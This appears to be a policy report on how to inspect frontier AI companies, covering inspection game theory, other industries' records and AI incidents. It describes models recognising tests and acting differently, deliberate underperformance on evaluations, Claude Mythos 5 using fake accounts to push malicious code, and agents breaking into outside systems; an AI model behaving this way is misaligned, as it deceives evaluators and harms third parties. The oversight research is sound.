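The drawback of committing to an inspection rate is that the authority pays for visits that find nothing. After several clean years, a legislature may want to cut the inspection budget, and a company that expects the cut has less reason to comply. A statute or a contract can make the commitment more credible. An authority that oversees hundreds of firms can also show that it keeps its promise by inspecting a fixed share of them every year. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so it might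 take years to tell whether an authority was keeping to its promised rate. To make this easier to check, the authority could draw the inspection dates by lot, leave them sealed with a third party and publish them afterwards.

### When the visits run out

Melvin Dresher devised a game in which the inspector has a fixed number of visits to spread over a larger number of periods. The other player breaks the rule in at most one period and can count the visits. Von Stengel gives a general solution. With one visit left and n months to go, the inspector should visit this month with probability

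1 / (n + F/g)

In a year with one visit, a penalty of four times the gain, and an inspector who always finds a violation in progress, the inspector visits in January with a probability of 1/16. If January passes without a visit, the probability for February is 1/15, and so on. At the start of the year, each of the first eleven months has a 1/16 chance of a visit, and December has the remaining 5/16.

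Even with this schedule, the developer can expect to keep 11/16 of its gain. One visit in twelve months is too few, and after it the developer knows it is safe until the new year. Leadership does not solve this, because the developer obeys only while the inspector has visits left. A law that requires "one surprise inspection a year" would leave the developer safe from inspection for the rest of the year after each visit. The authority can avoid this by fixing the average number of visits but not the number in any given year, so that a visit last week does not make another less likely this week.

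Von Stengel also extends the game to repeated violations, such as thefts of nuclear material, which is worth most to the thief once there is enough for a bomb. If the penalty is proportional to the reward, the inspector's best strategy does not depend on how many earlier violations succeeded. This is useful because inspectors seldom know how many violations they have missed.

### One visit a year, scheduled or random

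The lab that skipped its cyber tests did so for two months. Suppose inspectors can find such a violation only while it lasts, and a visit during those months has a 0.8 probability of finding it.

| | Lab starts just after a visit | Lab starts at a random moment |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled visit once a year | 0% | about 13% |
| Random visits, averaging one a year | about 12% | about 12% |

The 13 percent is the chance that the yearly visit falls in the two months (2/12) multiplied by 0.8. For random visits that are equally likely at every moment, the chance of detection is

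1 − e^(−0.8 × 2/12)

which is slightly lower because two visits sometimes fall in the same two months. Scheduled visits therefore do marginally better against a lab that stumbles into a violation, but they are useless against one that plans around them.

Neither schedule deters the developer in the earlier example, because deterrence there requires a 20 percent chance of detection. Random visits would reach this at an average of about 1.7 a year. Scheduled visits would have to take place at least every two months, or six times a year, because the developer could otherwise fit the whole run between two of them. Making visits unpredictable can therefore reduce the number needed by more than two-thirds.

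Scheduled visits, however, find a fault sooner on average than random ones if it lasts until somebody finds it, such as a forgotten account that can copy model weights without approval. Yearly scheduled visits would take nine months on average to find it. Random visits averaging one a year would take fifteen, because they are unevenly spaced and have a 37 percent chance of leaving a whole year without a visit.

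Good records make the date of an inspection matter less, because inspectors can still find missing tests after the run has ended if the lab can't alter its logs. The prospect of being caught later may deter the lab from skipping tests, even if the discovery would come too late to stop the run.

### When fixed dates are better

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz's *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (2020) compares the two approaches in a more general model. A firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random, but the firm can make high quality more likely through effort that nobody else sees. It earns more when the public thinks its quality is high. An inspection reveals the true quality, and the regulator publishes the result. The regulator wants the firm to keep up its effort at the lowest inspection cost, and may also value the information beyond its effect on effort, for instance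 because it can prevent an accident.

If the regulator cares only about effort, random visits at a constant rate are cheapest. The necessary number of visits a year is

(r + λ) · q / (1 − q), where q = k(r + λ)/λ

Here k is the cost of effort, λ is the rate at which quality changes, and r measures how much the firm prefers money now to money later. With fixed dates, the longest gap that still keeps the firm working is

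ln(1/q) / (r + λ)

Suppose r + λ is 1 and q is 0.5. Random visits then need to average one a year, while fixed visits must come every 8.3 months, or about 1.4 times a year. The fixed schedule needs more visits because it motivates the firm more than necessary just before a visit and barely enough just after one. If the gap between fixed visits is longer than 8.3 months, the firm slacks off after each visit and works hard only as the next approaches, which Varas and colleagues call "window dressing".

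Fixed dates are better if the regulator mainly wants information. A random schedule wastes some visits, because an inspector who returns after only a week will learn almost nothing new. Varas and colleagues give the example of American aircraft, which must have certain checks every 400 to 600 flight hours. Restaurant hygiene inspections, by contrast, are usually random, because a kitchen could clean up for a known date and relax afterwards.

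When both aims matter, the best policy can be a mixture in which each firm gets a "holiday" from inspections after each visit. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest in a pool where each faces the same chance of a visit every day.

In the model, random visits are better when inspections are expensive and good conduct is a burden on the firm. Both conditions seem to hold for frontier AI. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI takes six people four months, and a careful safety test can delay a launch. When inspections are cheap, the regulator can hold them so often that the firm keeps up its good conduct even when the dates are fixed.

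The inspection holiday would be a mistake for the two-month training run, however. In the model, a firm behaves during its holiday because poor quality tends to last until the next visit. If a lab skips tests for two months and then resumes them, inspectors who arrive later may find nothing wrong. The mixed policy works better for lasting problems, such as weak security or a poorly trained safety team, than for short violations that leave no trace.

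Fixed dates can also work better under other assumptions. Wagner and Knoepfle's *Relational enforcement* (2021) models a firm that can report its own failures to comply. In this model, the best inspections follow a regular cycle, and the inspector suspends them while the firm is admitting to a problem. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, so the model may be relevant to AI, but only for failures a company is willing to admit.

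Evidence from real inspections is less conclusive than the theory. Varas and colleagues cite a natural experiment on workplace safety in the United States, in which injury rates fell by 9.4 percent at companies that faced random inspections, compared with uninspected companies. This is good evidence that inspections work, but it does not show that surprise made the difference, because the comparison group had no inspections.

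### Surprising an AI company

Charnock, Williams and colleagues' *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers when outside assessors should work inside a developer. The simplest option is for both sides to agree on a visit when they think it would be useful. METR's first embedded assessment was arranged this way. One person spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 testing the company's monitoring of AI agents. But a developer that chooses the timing may pick a time when it expects a good result.

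A fixed schedule removes that choice but gives the company time to tidy its documents and coach its staff. Visits can also follow set events, such as a large jump in a model's abilities, so that assessors are on site when the risk has changed. But most such events are visible only inside the company, so the assessors depend on it to tell them.

An unannounced visit may require the company to vet the assessors, give them secure computers and find staff to supervise them. The company might even have to pause a large training run. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be less willing to accept such visits voluntarily. They also think surprise adds little when the company could not easily manipulate what the assessors are examining.

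A lab with a week's notice could run a missing test, remove an agent's excessive permissions or move an awkward conversation out of its usual messaging channels. Building a competent security team or forging months of logs would be much harder. Inspectors could therefore use surprise inspections for things a lab can change quickly and scheduled ones for the rest. Varas and colleagues point out that teachers similarly use surprise quizzes for material students could cram overnight and scheduled exams for material that takes months to learn.

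A company could also make surprise inspections less burdensome by vetting the inspection team and preparing its computers in advance, so that only the date of the visit is unknown. Everyone who knows the date then has to keep it secret, which may be difficult in a field where assessors and developers recruit from the same small group of people.

The choice of when to inspect also depends on how long a finding stays true. Gomez, Buick and colleagues' *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that conclusions about a model go out of date fastest, because the model and the techniques for attacking it keep changing. Conclusions about logging and access controls last longer, and those about board oversight longest. Annual audits therefore suit board oversight and stable controls. For sudden problems, Gomez and colleagues recommend rapid reviews that take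 six to eight weeks. A review that began on the first day of a two-month training run would finish only shortly before the run did.

Charnock and colleagues prefer resident assessors, whose permanent presence leaves no gap between visits for a lab to exploit. In the inspection game, this raises p to nearly 1. The assessors still have to be able to find the violation, and in the example with a gain of 100 and a penalty of 400, the developer would not be deterred if they found fewer than one violation in five. They could miss that many if they never saw the messages in which managers gave the relevant instructions. Staff may also censor themselves when assessors are around, and assessors who stay for years may grow too close to the company.

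### When the model recognises the test

Inspectors who test a model have to worry about the model's behaviour as well as the company's. A model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently. The test itself often contains clues. A typical test of honesty or obedience places the model in an invented company with a few files, made-up colleagues and an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave, while real work is messier. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of similar tests. Sometimes the model writes that it may be in a test while working through the problem, and sometimes the only sign of awareness is in its internal activity, which researchers need special tools to read.

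Models have become more aware of tests as they have become more capable. Cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's own investigations found Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 to be the most aware of their situation among its recent models.

A model can suspect it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Anthropic tried to measure how often suspicion did change behaviour by having an investigator with access to the model's internal activity review transcripts of its behavioural tests. A judge then scored each transcript for whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Cheema reports that it had in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

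Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether awareness of being tested made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a strong objection because if awareness mostly made the model more careful, the tests overstate how safe it is in ordinary use, and nobody can correct for this without knowing the size of the effect. Anthropic's August risk report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

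In the inspection game, evaluation awareness lowers d. If a model recognises half of the tests that would have exposed it and behaves well in them, d falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the required probability of inspection doubles from 25 to 50 percent. This estimate may be too optimistic, because it assumes that more inspections can make up for worse ones. If the model recognises a certain kind of test every time, inspectors learn nothing new by repeating it.

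Unannounced inspections do not solve this, because a model responds to what is in the test, and an artificial scenario looks just as artificial when the company isn't expecting the visit. They could make the problem worse if inspectors who arrive at short notice have to use ready-made tests that don't resemble the company's real work.

A recent disagreement shows how hard test results can be to interpret. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved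 or because the models were more aware of being evaluated. If awareness is the reason, the improvement could disappear when a model thinks it isn't being tested.

Models also make the opposite mistake and assume real people are part of a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues' *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes how AISI researchers recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

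Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seemed to think the situation wasn't real. This is sound advice, since a model that is careless about whether a situation is real may be just as careless outside the test. So a company should not be able to dismiss an alarming result by saying that the model knew it was in a simulation. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognised is still weak evidence of safety.

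The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses part of the problem. According to Apollo Research (2026), it requires evaluators to use methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving them, for instance by deliberately doing badly on tests, and requires developers to leave a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. An inspector could check the margin from documents, but checking that a model has not deceived anyone is much harder.

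### What records of real use add

Inspectors can partly get around evaluation awareness by reading records of what a model did in real use. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight of AI systems into audits before deployment, monitoring during operation and investigations after incidents. Records of real use supply evidence for monitoring and investigations. If a model mistakes a real task for a test, the record still shows what it did with real tools and real people's data.

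Records also allow a more useful kind of surprise, because inspectors can choose at random which tasks to examine months after the work was done. Neither the company nor the model could predict which ones, so they would have had to behave well on every task to prepare for the inspection. This works only if the company keeps complete logs and cannot edit them before handing them over.

Another advantage is the number of records. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million tasks. A test with 10,000 tasks would have only a 1 percent chance of triggering this behavior, while the records of ten million real tasks would contain about ten examples, though inspectors would still have to find them.

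Records can also show how the company behaved, which a test of the model alone could not. Charnock and colleagues note that agent logs and incident reports can show whether anyone noticed a problem, told the right people and dealt with it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that searching stored records can uncover incidents, but sometimes only months after they happen. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. That set contained a fourth case, from January, which had gone undiscovered for about seven months.

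Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. The review found the same four cases and no others as serious. These transcripts came largely from tests and training, not from customers' use, but the same method could work on records of internal deployment. Those records would be especially valuable to an inspector because they cover models that outsiders cannot test and raise fewer privacy concerns than customers' conversations.

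The search also had weaknesses that an outside inspector would need to examine. Anthropic chose which records to include, and one of its own models did most of the reading. A search that finds no violations is convincing only if the inspector can confirm that no set of transcripts is missing, as one was the first time, and can test the search by planting known violations.

Records cannot fully replace tests, because they cover only situations that have already arisen. A model that has never had the chance to copy its own weights will have a clean record on that point. Records may also become harder to interpret. Monitors often rely on the reasoning a model writes as it works, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Inspectors would then have to rely more on what the model did,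 such as which files it copied and which computers it contacted, and less on its written reasoning.

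## How tips and inspections have performed in other industries

Governments and companies have for decades relied on tips and inspections to deal with fraud, dangerous workplaces, secret weapons, pollution and reckless banks. The best-known figures are about fraud, and people often overinterpret them.

### Who finds fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) is a professional body for fraud investigators. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded their own employer. Each investigator described the largest such case they had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025.

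Tips uncovered 43 percent of these frauds, internal audits 15 percent and management reviews 13 percent. External audits uncovered only 2 percent, even though external auditors checked the financial statements of 83 percent of the organisations. Employees sent 55 percent of the tips, so employee tips uncovered about 24 percent of all the frauds. Many of the other tips came from customers and suppliers.

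Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied much larger frauds. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits against American companies from 1996 to 2004. They kept only companies with more than $750 million in assets and dropped weak cases, such as those that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. For each of the remaining 216 alleged frauds, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first brought it to light. In Enron's case, they credit the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, whom the press calls the Enron whistleblower.

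The companies' own boards and managers revealed about a third of the frauds. Among the 152 cases that others brought to light, employees exposed 17 percent, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5 percent, the media and industry regulators 13 percent each, auditors about 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. Industry regulators often came across the fraud while looking for something else, such as a breach of drug manufacturing rules.

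Dyck and colleagues explain this pattern partly by how easily each group gets information. Employees and industry regulators learn about a company through their normal work, while a short seller has to search through public accounts. Rewards also seem to matter. In healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. This comparison is better evidence for rewards than the awards the SEC has paid, because it includes industries where large rewards are rare.

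Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the whistleblower protections Congress passed in 2002 had any effect on whistleblowing by employees. Of the employee whistleblowers who gave their names, 82 percent said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

### What the shares leave out

Among known frauds in the ACFE figures, tips were the first means of detection about 21 times as often as external audits. The figures do not show what fraction of all fraud either method finds, because nobody can survey hidden frauds.

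*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much corporate fraud goes undetected. It uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and about one in five large American public companies. After the Enron scandal, Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors searched their accounts for another scandal. Other companies did not face the same suspicion. If fraud had been equally common in both groups beforehand, the extra scrutiny must explain any difference in how much was discovered.

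Ordinary scrutiny caught an estimated 33 percent of corporate frauds, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. The estimate comes from comparing Andersen's former clients, which came under extra scrutiny, with other companies. For example, if investigators later exposed old frauds at 3 percent of the former clients but only 1 percent of other companies, and fraud was equally common in both groups, then ordinary scrutiny caught at most one in three. The true figure would be lower if the extra scrutiny also missed some frauds, as it probably did. It would be higher if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies to begin with, but earlier studies that compared the two groups found no difference in their accounts.

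If the same rate applied to ACFE's cases, tips would find about 14 percent of all frauds (0.43 × 0.33) and external audits less than 1 percent. This estimate is rough because ACFE's cases are mostly much smaller, but it shows that even the most successful method can miss most of what it is supposed to find.

The shares also leave out deterrence. Imagine that 100 managers are tempted to steal and that 80 of them decide against it because auditors will check the books. Of the 20 who go ahead, colleagues report six, auditors catch one, and 13 get away with it. In a survey of the discovered frauds, tips would account for 86 percent and audits for 14 percent, even though audits deterred 80 thefts and caught another, while tips exposed only six.

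The share of fraud cases a group uncovers also depends on how hard the rules require it to look. In October 2002, American accountants adopted a standard that gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud. In Dyck and colleagues' first study, auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Public alarm may explain some of the increase, but the earlier figure was clearly not a limit on what auditors can find.

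ACFE probably overstates the effect of fraud awareness training on tips. It concludes that trained employees were more than twice as likely to send a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71 percent of the employees who sent one had been trained. However, 67 percent of the organisations in the survey trained their employees, so about two-thirds of these tips would have come from trained employees even if training made no difference. After adjusting for this, organisations with training were only about 1.2 times as likely to produce such a tip ((71/67) / (29/33)).

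ACFE's comparison of organisations with and without particular controls is more useful, though it has a similar weakness.

| Control | Organisations that had it | Median duration of fraud, with and without | Median loss, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | 44% | 8 and 16 months | $74,000 and $149,000 |
| Internal audit department | 80% | 12 and 18 months | $100,000 and $150,000 |
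| Hotline for tips | 73% | 12 and 17 months | $100,000 and $150,000 |
| External audit of accounts | 83% | 12 and 15 months | $100,000 and $150,000 |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | 8 and 12 months | $100,000 and $108,000 |

Frauds lasted half as long at organisations with surprise audits, which fits the theory that inspections are easier to evade when their dates are predictable. But larger organisations were more likely to use surprise audits (52 percent of those with at least 100 employees, compared with 16 percent of smaller ones), and they were also much more likely to have hotlines, training and fraud teams. Good management in general may therefore explain the shorter frauds. Ruling this out would require sending inspectors to some organisations and not others for reasons unrelated to how well they are run.

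### Random inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these employers with 409 that the agency had not inspected. The researchers matched each inspected employer with the uninspected one closest in size in the same industry and part of the state.

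This study is the source of the 9.4 percent fall in injuries that Varas and colleagues cite. The cost of injury claims fell by 26 percent relative to the uninspected companies. The improvement seemed to last at least five years. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Levine (2012) estimated very roughly that each inspection saved $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over that time, or about a tenth of a typical company's annual payroll.

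Random selection matters because inspectors normally go where something has already gone wrong. Inspected companies therefore tend to have more injuries than others, which can make inspections look harmful. Inspections can also look more helpful than they are. Suppose a factory that usually has four injuries a year has ten in one unlucky year. An inspector visits, and the next year it has four again. The number would probably have fallen without the visit, even though the visit seems to have prevented six injuries. When the agency picks companies at random, bad luck the year before doesn't affect which ones it visits.

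The researchers avoided another source of bias by using insurance claims to count injuries. Safety inspectors often tell companies to keep better injury logs, so a study based on those logs could find that injuries rose after an inspection simply because the company had started writing them down. An AI developer that starts recording incidents properly after an inspection could likewise appear to have more of them.

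The study was not quite a true experiment, because the researchers did not have the agency's original list of candidates and had to build their own comparison group from companies that were not inspected. The Department of Labor rated the causal evidence as "moderate" for this reason, though it noted that injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections. The finding of no harm to business is also less certain than the title suggests. The best estimate showed almost no change in sales, but the data could not rule out a fall of around 8 percent.

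Even so, this study is stronger evidence than the fraud surveys because it measures harm in a group that includes companies where nobody found anything. It probably understates the total benefit, since the threat of an inspection may also have made the uninspected companies more careful. But it covers only random inspections and only small and medium-sized businesses with a single site. Levine warned that it did not examine inspections that follow a complaint or an accident, which make up about half of American safety inspections.

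The inspectors also had an easy starting point, because they knew where each factory was and could see when a machine was missing a guard, whereas arms inspectors often have to find the factory first.

### Declared and undeclared weapons

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear facilities to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Under its usual agreements, a country declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. Before 1991, the agency focused more on whether declarations were correct than on whether they were complete.

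Iraq passed these inspections while it was working on a nuclear weapon. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much greater powers, and they discovered the programme. According to the Washington Institute, they found nuclear activities at thirty sites. Iraq had declared nuclear material at only one of them, Tuwaitha.

Inspectors did not watch even Tuwaitha closely. According to an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, the inspections did not cover most of Tuwaitha's buildings. Inspectors visited the others every April and November, and Iraq could use them for something else between visits. Iraq could exploit both the predictable dates and the limited scope, but the scope was the greater weakness.

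A simple formula shows why. Let c be the share of relevant sites that inspectors are allowed to visit, and d the chance that one visit to the right site finds the violation. If the violation is equally likely to be at any site and each visit has an independent chance of finding it, then n visits to every permitted site will find it with probability

c × (1 − (1 − d)^n)

More visits bring the part in brackets closer to one, but the total can never exceed c. If a government chooses a site at random and inspectors have access to one site in thirty, the chance of detection is at most 3.3 percent, even with daily visits. But a government that wants to hide something will use a site that inspectors cannot visit, which makes the chance zero.

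To correct this, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. According to the agency's own account of the reforms, a meaningful system has to look for undeclared activities by a state that is trying to deceive it. The protocol applies only in countries that have accepted it.

In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility near Natanz. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited in February 2003 and found that Iran was preparing to enrich uranium there. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) notes that the IAEA was at the time still moving away from its reliance on routine accounting of the nuclear material that countries declared.

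Iran argued that it did not yet have to declare the site. The version of the rules it followed required a declaration only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so a country could legally build most of an enrichment plant in secret. An AI law that applies only when a company releases a model leaves a similar gap for everything that happens before release.

The group that exposed Natanz wanted to overthrow Iran's government, and some of its later claims did not hold up. Its tip was valuable because inspectors could visit the site and check. FDD (2019), from a Washington research institute strongly critical of Iran, describes the agency's work in this period as a precedent for responding promptly to new disclosures.

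The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons provided for no routine inspections. After signing it, the Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme behind a network of apparently civilian laboratories. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of these laboratories in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work. The British and American governments then pressed for access, and their experts toured several sites in January 1991. Their hosts restricted what they could see and denied that the programme was offensive. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the offensive programme in 1992.

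Pasechnik's case shows how much one insider can reveal, but also how long it can take. The network employed tens of thousands of people, yet the programme ran for more than fifteen years after the treaty before one of its senior scientists exposed it. Many of the staff probably knew only their own part of the work, and those who knew more had good reason to fear punishment and no one inside the country they could safely tell. Under such conditions, years may pass before anyone reports a programme, even one with a very large workforce.

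SIPRI (2023), a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, published a participant's account of how inspectors verified the end of South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. South Africa had secretly dismantled seven nuclear devices by 1991, announced this in 1993, and invited the IAEA to visit every site involved. Inspectors could check whether the declaration was complete because the government wanted them to succeed. The same agency had missed most of Iraq's programme, largely because it lacked the access and cooperation that South Africa provided.

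Tips and inspections therefore complement each other. An insider can name a place that is missing from the declaration, and an inspector can check whether the insider is right, as happened later with the blood-testing company Theranos.

### Who chooses and pays the inspector

An inspector with full access can still write a false report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required many polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported honestly risked losing the customer.

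*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group carried on as before. In the other, they randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

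Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories then cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

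This experiment is the strongest evidence available on the independence of inspectors. Random assignment rules out the possibility that honest auditors went to cleaner factories, and the experiment measured pollution as well as paperwork. Its main limitation is that it gave auditors a new source of pay, random assignment, repeat checks and accuracy bonuses all at once, so the results don't show how much any one of these would achieve alone. In particular, they don't show that changing who pays the auditor would be enough if the company still chose the auditor.

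American auditors face similar pressure. In the study of large corporate frauds, 50 percent of auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with 14 to 15 percent of auditors whose client's fraud was exposed some other way. Dyck and colleagues found no significant evidence that the auditors who exposed fraud won new business to make up for the loss, so an auditor who cared only about income would do better to let someone else find the fraud.

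### An examiner inside Goldman Sachs

Inspectors who are public employees do not depend on the inspected company for fees, but they can still come under pressure. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks and stations examiners inside them. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to this kind of supervision, so the record of that supervision is especially relevant to AI.

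In a review for the New York Fed after the 2008 financial crisis, finance professor David Beim urged it to hire people who would challenge the banks and speak their minds. ProPublica reported that Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years of compliance experience, seemed to be such a person. The New York Fed placed her at Goldman Sachs in late 2011, and she concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change that finding, and she refused. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months.

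Segarra had secretly made about 46 hours of recordings, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in September 2014. ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes* quoted Senator Sherrod Brown as saying that the recordings supported the suspicion that regulators were "too cozy" with the industry. The New York Fed said it had dismissed her for unrelated reasons, PBS News Hour reported, and its president, William Dudley, told senators at a hearing that supervision was stronger than ever. Shortly before the hearing, the Federal Reserve Board in Washington announced a review of whether examiners' views were reaching senior officials.

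Segarra also sued, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2014, in part because the statute she relied on protected only reports of possible violations of a law or regulation, and the supervisory guidance she believed Goldman had failed to meet was neither. An AI employee who reports a breach of good practice that breaks no law has a similar problem.

Segarra's recordings come from one examiner at one bank, so they cannot show how often supervisors soften findings, and they do not settle why she lost her job. They do reveal a weakness in resident inspection that better access would not fix. Segarra was inside the bank, asked her questions and reached a conclusion, but her own employer then disagreed with her. If an embedded assessor's organisation values its relationship with the company too highly, it can drop a finding without the company having to remove it from the report.

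Longer visits could make this worse, but rotating examiners between banks every few years would not have prevented Segarra's dispute, which arose within months. A more direct remedy would be to let each assessor record a dissent that managers cannot delete and that goes to the board or a regulator. At an AI company, such a rule would have to cover the assessors' own organisation as well as the developer.

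### A handful of companies

The case for relying on insiders is probably stronger in frontier AI than in fraud, because outsiders know so little about models before their release. But this also means that fewer people can send a tip. Customers and suppliers sent almost a third of the tips in ACFE's cases, and short sellers and journalists exposed more than a quarter of the large frauds that outsiders and employees revealed. Few of these people would notice anything unusual about a model that only its developer uses. If other methods worked as well as they do in fraud, the 43 percent figure would therefore overstate what an AI regulator could expect from tips.

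Having thousands of employees does not make up for this. The Soviet case suggests that the number of employees who understand what is happening and can safely report it matters more than the total.

Rewards may carry over better to AI, provided there is a penalty to share with the whistleblower. The healthcare result concerns educated employees in large organisations who knew things their regulator did not, and AI engineers are in a similar position.

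The California result supports random inspections in general, but it is not a reason to expect a 9.4 percent improvement at AI companies. California's inspectors had written safety standards and decades of experience with the same hazards. The study would also be hard to repeat with AI developers, because the effect was barely detectable with 409 companies in each group and there are perhaps five to ten frontier developers in the world.

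An authority could instead randomise inspections within each company. If a developer ran 200 internal projects a year, inspectors could examine 100 chosen at random and later compare how many in each half had skipped a required test. Staff talk to one another, so people on uninspected projects might become more careful too, which would make the inspections look less effective than they were. The comparison would still provide better evidence than anyone now has on whether inspecting AI companies changes what they do.

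The Gujarat reforms would need some adjustment for AI. Developers could easily pay into a central fund, and a second team could repeat some of an assessor's tests without warning. Assigning assessors at random is harder, because there are so few and they specialise. Goodfire, for example, studies the internal workings of models and could not easily replace a group that tests for biological risks. But a regulator or an independent fund, instead of the company, could pick from a short list of qualified organisations and decide which of them returns the following year.

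The lesson from Iraq is the hardest to apply to AI. An inspector at an AI company can check whether the records of a declared training run are correct, but also needs to know whether the company has declared every run. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and look for traces of it on walls and equipment, but a model's weights can fit on a few storage drives, and a copy leaves no such traces.

Computing hardware is the nearest equivalent to nuclear material, because advanced chips are expensive and easy to count. Suppose a developer's chips could have done 100 units of work in a quarter, and its declared training runs and other uses add up to 70. Inspectors could ask about the other 30 units, which are enough to hide a large training run. This check would be much less useful for small runs. If an existing model could be made dangerous with half a unit of further training, inspectors could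 easily mistake the gap for an ordinary accounting error, and they would probably need an insider to tell them about the training.

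## How dangerous events at AI companies came to light

Fraud researchers have thousands of cases to study, but only about a dozen dangerous events in frontier AI are well documented. Most date from 2026 and involve agents that got into other people's systems.

In the table, "first notice" means whoever is known to have first recognised that something was wrong. This could be an insider, an outside assessor, the company's own monitoring, the injured party, or a journalist or other investigator. The delay is the time from the start of the event until the public heard of it. This is often longer than the time it took to detect the problem, because a company can find and stop a problem long before telling the public.

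| Event | First notice | Made public by | Delay | Could a protected tip or scheduled inspection have found it sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024: OpenAI hurries safety tests of GPT-4o | Insiders | Press, July 2024 | Two months | Tip: yes. Inspection: very unlikely |
| April 2025: OpenAI gives some testers of its o3 model less than a week | Insiders | Press, April 11, 2025 | Days | No |
| September 2025: Anthropic detects state-sponsored spies using Claude | Company's monitoring | Anthropic, November 2025 | About two months from detection | Unlikely |
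| January 2026: an early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | Company's monitoring, in August | Anthropic, September 9 | Over seven months | Inspection: possibly |
| From April 2026: three other Claude models break into three organisations' systems | Company's monitoring, in July | Anthropic, July 30 | Up to four months | Inspection: possibly |
| From May 2026: OpenAI's agents take over a German-language wiki | Outside investigators, in late August; OpenAI staff possibly earlier | Investigators and press, September 4 | Three to four months | Tip: yes |
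| July 11–13, 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Injured party | Hugging Face, July 16; OpenAI, July 21 | Five days; ten until the public knew whose agents they were | Either: possibly, from earlier warnings |
| July 2026: Claude Mythos 5 uses fake accounts against a real developer | Outside assessor | UK AI Security Institute, August 4 | Five weeks at most | No |
| July 2026: Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | Company's monitoring | Anthropic, October 9 | Ten weeks or more | Inspection: possibly |
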